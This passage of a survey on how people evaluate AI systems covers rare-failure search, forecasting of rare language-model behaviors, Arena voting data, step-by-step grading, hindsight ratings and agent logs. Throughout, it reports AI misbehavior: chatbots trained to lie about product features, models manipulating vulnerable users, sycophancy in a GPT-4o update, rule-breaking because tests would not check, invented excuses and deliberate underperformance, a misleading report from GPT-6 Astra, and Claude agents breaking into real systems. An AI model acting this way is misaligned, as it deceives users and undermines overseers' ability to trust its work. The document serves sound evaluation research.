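All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors exploring the environment. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with unsafe states and repeated the whole procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before, so it could learn to avoid falls without any appearing in the recordings. The rating instructions help explain this, because contractors had to give the lowest rating as soon as the agent came close to the edge.

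Some failures have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe grip from a broken cup. They suggest that a model could sometimes learn from harmless versions of such failures, such as dropped plastic cups.

Rare successes were also a problem. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors used simple labels and marked behavior as good only at the moment of eating, the agent barely managed to eat one apple per episode. Sketches worked better because they also gave credit for approaching an apple. The generated videos were often blurry, with apples that flickered in and out of view, and a generated failure is of little use if the evaluator can't recognize it. Contractors were to draw a zero whenever they could not tell what was happening.

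### Stopping the agent as feedback

In another group of methods, a person watches the agent live and judges its behavior by stepping in when something is about to go wrong. In Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), *Trial without Error*, two of the researchers watched every frame of slowed-down Atari games for about four hours per game. They blocked any action that would cause what they had defined as a catastrophe, such as dying on the first level of Road Runner, and substituted a safe action. Every frame was therefore labeled "blocked" or "allowed". The software used these labels to train a program called a blocker, which took over when the person left.

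The person saw all of the agent's behavior during the period of oversight and none of it afterward. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, the blocker prevented all of them. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version had worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it, so that it could repeat a part of the level where it scored well. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this position looked too different from the blocker's training examples. But they also found mistakes in the labels, and spending 20 minutes correcting them and then retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The failure was therefore probably due in large part to faulty labels, and not only to missing footage.

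Saunders and colleagues estimate the watching time C as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person needs per observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. For Pong, the figures were 0.8 seconds, 120 catastrophes and 166 observations, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them.

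Blocking works only if the danger is apparent at the last moment, so the researchers chose catastrophes that met this condition. Losing a point in Pong would not have met it, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier, when an observer sees nothing to block.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study people who stop an agent because their annoyance has built up, like a passenger who has had enough of a driver. They call the setup a Termination Markov Decision Process. Its formula for the probability that the person ends the episode at step h is

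$$P(\text{stop at } h) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t - b\Big)$$

where c_t is how much step t bothers the person and b represents their patience. If b is 4, the person stops an agent that has done nothing wrong 1.8 percent of the time at each step. The probability is 12 percent when the costs add up to 2, and 50 percent when they add up to 4.

The software infers the costs from the stops and from all the steps at which the person let the agent continue. This gives far more information about an episode than a single verdict at the end would. However, the software also treats not stopping the agent as approval, although the supervisor may have looked away.

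To test the method on human data, Tennenholtz and colleagues had five people watch recordings of a simulated car and stop it in moments of "continual discomfort", which produced 512 stops. The researchers trained a model to imitate these people and used it to interrupt new agents. The agents earned points for overtaking other cars until the model stopped them.

| How the agent learned | Average score |
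|---|---|
| Without allowing for stops | 4.9 |
| With a fixed penalty for each stop | 7.4 |
| With inferred costs | 8.3 |
| With inferred costs, also deducted from the reward at every step | 11.8 |

A higher score shows that an agent drove profitably and went longer without being stopped, but not that the original five people would have been comfortable in the car.

Robotics researchers use interventions in similar ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over. The paper notes that such systems generally still need an operator to monitor the robot and choose when to step in. In its own method, a second agent makes these decisions and the person serves as a backup.

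An intervention also removes evidence. Once someone stops the car, nobody finds out whether it would have crashed.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer might test a language model on a few thousand prompts before release, while users will send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They measure each prompt by its elicitation probability p, the chance that submitting it once produces the harmful behavior. This probability can differ even among prompts that all received harmless answers, and the method relies on those differences.

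The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The line has the form

$$\psi_{\text{worst}}(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

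The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Extending the line gives a predicted probability of about 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

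Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used up to 1,000 of them to predict how bad the worst of up to 90,000 others would be. Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error across all forecasts, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

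Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating any answers. But a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

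Small probabilities of harm add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce the computation needed for the first step. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method estimates such probabilities from fewer samples and uses extreme value theory to predict the risk from new prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts many answers and periodically shifts the sampling effort to the beginnings that seem most likely to turn harmful, which it identifies from the model's internal activity. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden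 Failure Discovery* (2026) instead ranks the prompts that passed a quick test, so that developers can retry the most suspicious ones.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model on simulated conversations that resemble real use. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, and they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real traffic they had set aside to check them against. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of ChatGPT traffic. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a behavior at that rate takes about 100,000 random conversations with no example of it. A language model did all the labeling and judged only the last response in each conversation.

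None of these methods shows anything to a human evaluator by itself, but a developer could use the scores to decide which prompts and answers people should look at.

### Failures outside the search

A search can find only the failures that its generator can produce. ReQueST can't produce an accident that its environment model can't represent. The failure predictor for the humanoid chooses among a fixed set of starting poses, so it will never find a fall caused by ice. In the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same generator, but real users invent new uses and attackers adapt to the model.

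*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how a forecast can fail even when the test and later use draw on the same source. Suppose a fraction ε of all cases belongs to a rare type with its own kind of failure. The probability that m test cases include none of this type, while N later cases include at least one, is approximately

$$e^{-m\varepsilon}\,\big(1 - e^{-N\varepsilon}\big)$$

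If a rare type of failure has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in each use, there is a 99 percent chance that a test of 1,000 cases will miss it and that it will then occur at least once in a million uses. When the test misses it, a line fitted to the test cases describes only the ordinary failures, so extending the line can't predict the rare type.

Jones and colleagues also criticize searches that optimize a prompt until the model misbehaves. Such a search may find a prompt too strange for any user to write, or miss a common failure because it varied the wrong thing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that an optimized search shows where a model fails but not how likely the failure is in ordinary use.

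Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests find several failures, the developer uses the estimate from those tests. Otherwise, the developer uses the estimate from the guided tests. This at most doubles the number of tests needed, and the random tests can still find failures to which the predictor assigns a low probability.

### Correcting the frequencies

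Deliberate sampling makes failures look more common than they are. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each test case much as survey statisticians weight the answers of people they deliberately oversample:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\; \text{fail}(x_i)$$

P(x) is the probability of case x in ordinary use, Q(x) is its probability in the test, and fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

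Suppose 1 percent of a robot's starting poses are awkward, and it falls from 1 percent of those, or once in 10,000 episodes. A tester runs 1,000 episodes and uses awkward poses for half of them. The robot falls about five times, a rate of 0.5 percent, which is 50 times too high. To correct for the extra awkward poses, the tester weights each fall by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000.

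Uesato and colleagues used such weights to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence. This took 750 episodes for the driving agent, compared with 11,000 with random sampling, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. Estimating a rate requires many more episodes than finding one failure, because the sample has to include every important kind of failure.

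The correction becomes unreliable if the search undersamples a kind of failure. Suppose the robot also falls once in 10,000 episodes from ordinary poses. A tester who runs only 500 episodes from those poses has a 95 percent chance of seeing no such fall, and the estimate is then about half the true rate. If one does occur, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to roughly ten times the true rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes random cases into the test to keep the weights from becoming extreme.

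A reward model doesn't always need these weights. A fall is equally bad whether it happens once in ten episodes or once in 10,000, so evaluators can judge a clip of a fall the same way even if it was deliberately selected. Frequencies matter when chance decides the outcome, as in the gambling example by Gao and colleagues. A search that collects mainly lost gambles could teach the reward model to reject good bets.

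## Rating language-model responses: prompts, single turns and later consequences

Most people who rate language models see ordinary conversations, not ones found by deliberately searching for failures. What they see depends on whose prompts the developers collect, which models respond, and where the conversation stops. Public information about this comes mainly from one well-documented early project, some open datasets, and websites where volunteers vote on responses.

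### The prompts and responses behind InstructGPT

The prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early project, came mainly from a test page. Ouyang and colleagues identified near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long identical beginning. This kept one customer's template from filling the dataset. But someone who kept extending a conversation on the test page would also have produced prompts with identical beginnings, so the rule may have removed some turns of long conversations.

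Of the remaining prompts used for the reward model, 45.6 percent asked the model to generate text, 12.4 percent were open questions and 8.4 percent were chat. More than 96 percent of the dataset was in English. Contractors had to write the prompts for the first model because users of the older GPT-3 models rarely wrote instructions.

Contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the responses instead. Most of the responses that contractors ranked came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Contractors therefore saw mostly earlier behavior, much as evaluators in the Atari experiments saw mostly early play. People also compared the finished models' responses in the final tests, but those comparisons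 were not used for training.

At first, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to judge a response's consequences by marking whether it was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response, especially when the prompt came from a test page. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

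Several of these problems were too rare on ordinary prompts to reveal a significant difference between models. To study toxic language, the researchers used a separate set of prompts and sampled evenly across levels of toxicity, so contractors saw many more provocative prompts than a random sample would have contained.

Contractors prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, even when a user asked for something harmful, but prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A response that helped with a harmful request could therefore rank high in the training data and low in the evaluation, although people saw the same text both times.

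### How many votes follow a single turn

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. The best public figures on how many turns people see before judging come from voting sites. The largest, now called Arena, started as Chatbot Arena and then became LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and can continue the conversation before voting for one or declaring a tie.

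LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected votes on models that search the web.

| Dataset | What it counts | More than one turn |
|---|---|---|
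| LMArena, text | First vote of each session | 17.8% |
| Compar:IA | 137,293 votes with a clear winner, in French | 11.3% |
| Search Arena | More than 24,000 pairs of conversations | About a fifth |

So between about 80 and 90 percent of these judgments concern a single exchange. The LMArena figure needs a qualification, because it leaves out votes that people cast later in the same session. About 30 percent of all votes are of this kind, and they always have earlier turns behind them. Adding them in, roughly 42 percent of votes on the site follow some earlier conversation:

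$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.178 \approx 0.42$$

The earlier turns in a conversation often came from other models. After each vote, the site reveals the two models' names and draws a new pair, and both new models continue from the winning response. After a tie, each continues from the response on its own side. If a model wins a vote with a flawed plan and the flaw surfaces three turns later, two other models are probably dealing with it by then. A session can therefore have dozens of votes without showing how any one model behaves over a long conversation.

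Changing models during a session also affects the scores. Google's Gemini models won less often on later votes in a session than on first votes. The drop from the first vote to the second was smaller when the previous winning response had come from another Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later votes, and a single-turn score would not show either pattern.

On Compar:IA, 11.2 percent of conversations continued after the vote. Zilinskas and colleagues correctly left the later turns out of their analysis, because they wanted to measure only what voters had seen. Some of these users may have found an error in the winning answer after voting for it, which the vote would not reflect. The analysis also excludes ties, so it omits conversations in which both models failed and the user preferred neither.

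People who vote on a single exchange also have little besides the text to judge by. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning, after they accounted for length, vocabulary and which model wrote it. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50 to about 53 percent. The association was much weaker in conversations with several turns. But users decide whether to continue, so longer conversations may differ in other ways, and the comparison can't show that further turns make people less receptive to formatting.

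A model can answer single questions well and still lose track over several turns. *TurnWise* (2026) tests for this by comparing a model's response at the end of a conversation with its response to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational response wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model's responses worse. The results indicate that conversational ability is a separate skill that single-turn ratings don't measure.

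Developers can choose to collect longer conversations. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares two open datasets used to train chat models after their initial training. In Tulu, 95.5 percent of the examples have one turn, while in SmolTalk 70 percent have several. These are training examples, not human ratings, but they show how much the share of longer conversations depends on the people who assemble the data.

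Arena has recently moved toward longer conversations. In March 2026 it began converting 10 percent of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into contests between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the votes have counted toward its rankings since May 2026. These votes follow earlier turns and tend to involve longer and harder requests. They also introduced two new biases, one toward the model on the left and one toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. If a user skips the vote, the conversation doesn't count, so again some behavior that people saw goes unlabeled.

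Even a very large site collects few judgments on unusual tasks. In November 2025, Arena classified only 5.5 percent of its prompts as expert-level. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) mentions limits on votes per IP address and the removal of the most frequent prompts, such as the top 0.1 percent. It contains no separate rule for refusals and no limit on conversation length.

### Which models' responses people see

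A voting site also has to decide which two models answer each prompt. Under LMArena's rules of May 2025, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had collected 3,000 votes. The ten highest-ranked models had a weight of 3, and other models generally had a weight of 1. Suppose the site offered one new model, ten leading models and 39 others. The leading ten would then make up a fifth of the models but about 41 percent of all appearances:

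$$\frac{10 \times 3}{1 \times 5 + 10 \times 3 + 39 \times 1} = \frac{30}{74} \approx 41\%$$

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how Chatbot Arena worked in practice from January 2024 to April 2025, combining several sources that covered about two million contests, 243 models and 42 providers. On some days, models from Google or OpenAI made up as much as 34 percent of the sample, ten times the highest rate for providers such as the Allen Institute for AI. They estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent.

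"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from the contests without notice to their developers, though the official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Of the models removed this way, 64 percent were open models, which anyone can download. Some large companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

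Arena disputed several of these points in a public reply.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of the data | 29.7% for models with open weights, 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models |
| Why some models appear more often | The site favors large commercial providers | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience |
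| Private testing | Choosing the best of many versions inflates scores | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive |
| Access to private testing | A few providers benefit from an unstated policy | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any provider may take part |
| Value of the data for training | Up to 112% better on the ArenaHard test | That test has 500 prompts and an AI judge, so it proves nothing about human votes |

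The dispute over open models is smaller than it looks. The two figures from Singh and colleagues add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's own figure. Arena had objected to the 8.8 percent figure as if it covered all open models. The two sides agree that the leading models appear more often, and disagree mainly about whether this is fair. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the site and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has submitted models to it.

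Unequal sampling need not distort the ranking, because Arena reweights the votes to correct for it when it calculates scores. But reweighting can't add votes for a model the site has retired, and it doesn't change which responses people read. Visitors see the strongest models most often, so they report fewer failures of the weaker ones, which other people may still be using.

Arena's description of its sampling has become less specific since the 2025 rules, which gave numbers. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in its version of April 30, describes sampling as "typically uniform" but mentions increased sampling for new and leading models. The later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, refers only to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Both versions guarantee that at least 20 percent of contests involve only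 publicly available models. Up to 80 percent may therefore include an unreleased model, whose results the public never learns if the developer doesn't release it.

### Stopping at the first wrong step

Developers can also ask people to judge a response step by step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as valid but misleading steps. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution.

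The researchers didn't want to spend people's time on obvious mistakes, so they chose solutions in four stages:

1. The language model writes many solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one.
3. The current reward model scores the solutions, and the program picks those with a wrong answer and a high score.
4. Contractors label the steps, and the researchers periodically retrain the reward model on the new labels.

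Every solution with a wrong answer contains at least one mistake, and if the solution scores highly, the reward model has missed it. Unlike disagreement sampling, selecting such solutions can reveal errors that all the reward models share, because the answer key provides an independent check, but it works only for tasks that have an answer key.

Testing the selection rule with human labels at full scale would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues measured its benefit in a smaller experiment, using their best reward model to label solutions in place of the contractors. They chose 80 percent of the solutions for being wrong and convincing, and the rest were the most convincing ones left, right or wrong. Training a new reward model to the same level took about 2.6 times as many solutions when they were chosen at random.

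This method directs people's attention to failures, the opposite of what RandomFragmenter does in a variable-length task. But it favors failures with wrong final answers. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning passes the check in the second stage, so the rule for wrong answers never picks it. The reward model seems to have learned to recognize many such solutions anyway. When Lightman and colleagues used it to grade whole solutions, smaller models trained on those grades did better than ones trained on a check of the final answer. They attribute this to the reward model having graded solutions with right answers but bad reasoning more accurately.

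Within each solution, the researchers used labels only up to the first wrong step, for two reasons. First, they wanted a fair comparison with reward models that learn only whether a solution is right or wrong, and labels on later steps would have given step-by-step training an even larger information advantage. Second, finding the first mistake takes a person about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is correct, at least when there is no easy way to check the answer.

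Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4. The contractor labels only the first four steps, even though the other six were also on the screen. If step 7 contains a second, worse mistake or an attempt to fix the first one, the reward model doesn't learn about it from this solution.

This gap does little harm when choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so if the reward model gives step 4 a probability of 0.05, the solution scores at most 0.05 whatever comes later. With this method, their reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the test problems. The gap matters more for models that reason at length and revise their own work, because their later steps determine whether an early mistake has any consequences.

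Other projects treat the later steps differently. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a rule under which annotators find the first significant error and all later steps automatically count as incorrect. In the example, steps 5 to 10 would all get a negative label, including any that were sound in themselves. *OPV* (2025) has an AI system look for the first wrong step in long solutions, but its instructions allow for mistakes that the solution later corrects. A successful repair at step 7 could then keep step 4 from getting a negative label, but only because the checker reads past step 4.

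### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In mathematics, a mistake is visible on the page. The value of advice often depends on what happens after the conversation, when the evaluator has already given a verdict. *RLHS* compares ratings given right after a conversation with ratings given once the evaluator has seen how things turned out. The difference can be written as

$$\text{immediate} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[\,U(s)\,], \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[\,U(s)\,]$$

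Here s is the true state of affairs, such as whether a television has the feature the customer wants, and U(s) is how well the customer's decision works out in that state. For an immediate rating, the evaluator averages U(s) over their own beliefs b. For a hindsight rating, the outcome comes from a separate model of the world, P. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by changing b, but its words have no effect on P.

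In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who can choose among three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see the table of features. The researchers score the result as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none of the three available is 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and the score is 0. Suppose it instead lies that the cheapest one is 8K, and the customer is 90 percent sure this is true. The customer then expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the lie gets a better immediate rating than the truth, even though the purchase turns out to be worth −1 after delivery.

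The researchers trained chatbots based on Llama 2 and Llama 3 on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true score fell below zero, meaning customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the true score both rose, and the true score ended above zero. Hindsight ratings worked even when the evaluator learned only part of the outcome.

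Chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses showed the same pattern. The shopping chatbot also did worse on unrelated tests of truthfulness after training on immediate ratings, and better after training on hindsight ratings. In an online study, people who used the chatbots trained with hindsight got better results and were more satisfied.

This is unusually direct evidence that hiding consequences does harm, because the researchers changed what evaluators saw and then measured how the trained chatbots behaved. But the evaluators who supplied the training data were simulated, and the outcomes were easy to simulate because the most important one was a single fact in a table. To apply the method to medical or financial advice, developers would have to simulate events over months or years. Errors in the simulation are less dangerous than an evaluator's false beliefs, because the chatbot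 can't exploit them through what it tells the customer. However, the evaluator still can't see any consequence that the simulation leaves out.

By showing evaluators a simulated outcome, the study also leaves them less to guess about what users would do with a response. Ouyang and colleagues had dropped their question about potential harm because it required contractors to make that guess.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

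In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, had concluded by April 27 that the behavior was unacceptable, and began to restore the previous version on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback"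 and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A user who clicks thumbs-up judges a response right after reading it. If the response encourages them to quit their job, they rate it before seeing the consequences, as in the shopping experiment. Users also choose which responses to rate, so the rated responses are not a random sample.

Before the release, the update went through several checks:

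| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behavior and ability | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts inside OpenAI | Some testers felt that the model was "slightly off" |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None existed for releases |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The testers had not explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

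Limited coverage was only part of the problem, because some testers had seen the behavior and noticed that something was wrong. Their remarks weren't quantified, while the user trial produced averages that looked good. Showing the testers more conversations might have helped them describe the fault more precisely, but it would not have given their opinion more weight. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

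The case is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because OpenAI made several changes at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company hasn't published how much the thumbs data contributed or how many testers had doubts.

### Harm to a small share of users

The sycophantic update affected so many people that OpenAI noticed it within days. A model that behaves badly toward only a few users is harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2 percent were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

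An average rating barely registers this. Suppose all users rate a model 4 out of 5. An update then improves the ordinary responses slightly, to 4.1, but the model manipulates 2 percent of users, who are outraged and give it a 1. The average still rises:

$$0.98 \times 4.1 + 0.02 \times 1 \approx 4.04$$

In practice, the manipulated users may be the most satisfied, since the model learned the behavior through training to win their approval. If they give it a 5, the average is about 4.12, and the update looks even better. More ratings would make either average more precise but no more informative about the 2 percent, who would number two million in a service with 100 million users.

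Independent readers would have a better chance of noticing manipulation than the users themselves, because they aren't the ones being manipulated. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about 20 would involve a vulnerable user, and an independent reader might recognize the manipulation in them. A sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of including no vulnerable users. Detection is least likely when testers write the prompts, because the models in these experiments responded to signs of vulnerability. A tester who never sounds vulnerable would see only the good behavior, however many conversations they had.

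Developers could sort conversations by type of user and rate each group separately, or show evaluators more conversations with people who seem vulnerable. Both require some idea of which users are at risk, and a model trained on feedback could pick up signs its developers hadn't thought of. Williams and Carroll simulated their users and decided how many were vulnerable, so their results show that models can learn to target a minority of users, but not how often deployed models do.

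## Rating long agent runs: final products, reports and full logs

An AI agent that works alone for hours produces far more material than a chatbot giving a single answer. It may open files, run programs, search the web and revise its own code before it delivers a finished product. A log records every action and its result, and usually also the model's reasoning, which is the text the model writes while working out what to do next. Evaluators can judge the product, the agent's report on its work, or the log.

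### How long the logs are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The 27 hours describes the difficulty of the task, not the agent's working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI simulated a test in which models operate a computer and found that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

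Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines much longer runs, of roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the log of one contains 1,881 actions. No published study appears to have measured how long people take to read such a log. Reading this one would take more than five hours at ten seconds per action, and about 31 hours at a minute per action.

The number of logs is a bigger obstacle than their length. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. At just ten minutes per log, one person would need four working weeks to read them all, while METR's whole evaluation typically takes one or two.

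### Judging the finished work

Most graders see only the final product. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. Graders judge the deliverable, such as a document or spreadsheet, much as a client would judge a contractor's work. This is reasonable when everything the client cares about is in the file.

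The research group Epoch AI grades models by the standard it sets for its own employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular Epoch tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and checked the results against a list of requirements. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The best two models scored 65 percent. Some faults were obvious from the product. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, had many samples of Epoch's style to work from but produced a cluttered chart that showed too much.

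A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Careful human grading can thus reveal differences that automatic scoring misses. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

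Even a careful grader can't tell from a finished file whether the agent broke the rules while making it. Anthropic used a language model to search Claude Mythos 5's training episodes for cases in which Mythos 5 recognized a rule, justified ignoring it and then broke it. The search flagged 3.4 percent of episodes early in training, 1.7 percent midway and 2 percent late.

Mythos 5's most common argument for breaking a rule, found in 42 percent of the flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for the violation. In one example, it noted that force-quitting and restarting a program was technically against the instructions, but that the grading depended only on the file's final state. If the 42 percent held throughout training, Mythos 5 broke a rule for this reason in about 0.7 to 1.4 percent of episodes. A grader who saw only the file could not have distinguished many of these episodes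 from honest ones.

### What a report can leave out

Agents often deliver a written report with their work or as the work itself. In one of the Epoch tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly with a high enough limit, losing 22 percent of its runs lowers its apparent score to about 62 percent. A reader who trusted the report would conclude that the model was weak. To find the real cause, the reader would have to check the limit or open some of the failed runs.

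Reports can also omit problems. Suppose an agent can't find a file it needs, fills the gap with a guess and doesn't mention this in its report. Test designers who removed the file on purpose can catch the omission because they know the file was missing, but a customer may not know this.

Evaluators find it even harder to notice when an agent could have done better. Anthropic found that the model had invented an excuse for giving up in about 19 percent of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training. In one example, it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible. An agent might also do worse work on some kinds of task without disclosing it. For example, it might complete 16 percent of the graded items in a set of coding tasks, but only 10 percent when the instructions give a different purpose for the same work.

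A single poor result in such a test looks like an honest failure, and reading that one product more carefully would not help much. To detect the underperformance, an evaluator has to compare many results under both descriptions. If the graded items were independent, the evaluator would need roughly 500 under each description for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

### How four break-ins came to light

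In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated machine and retrieve secret text. The instructions stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had given it access.

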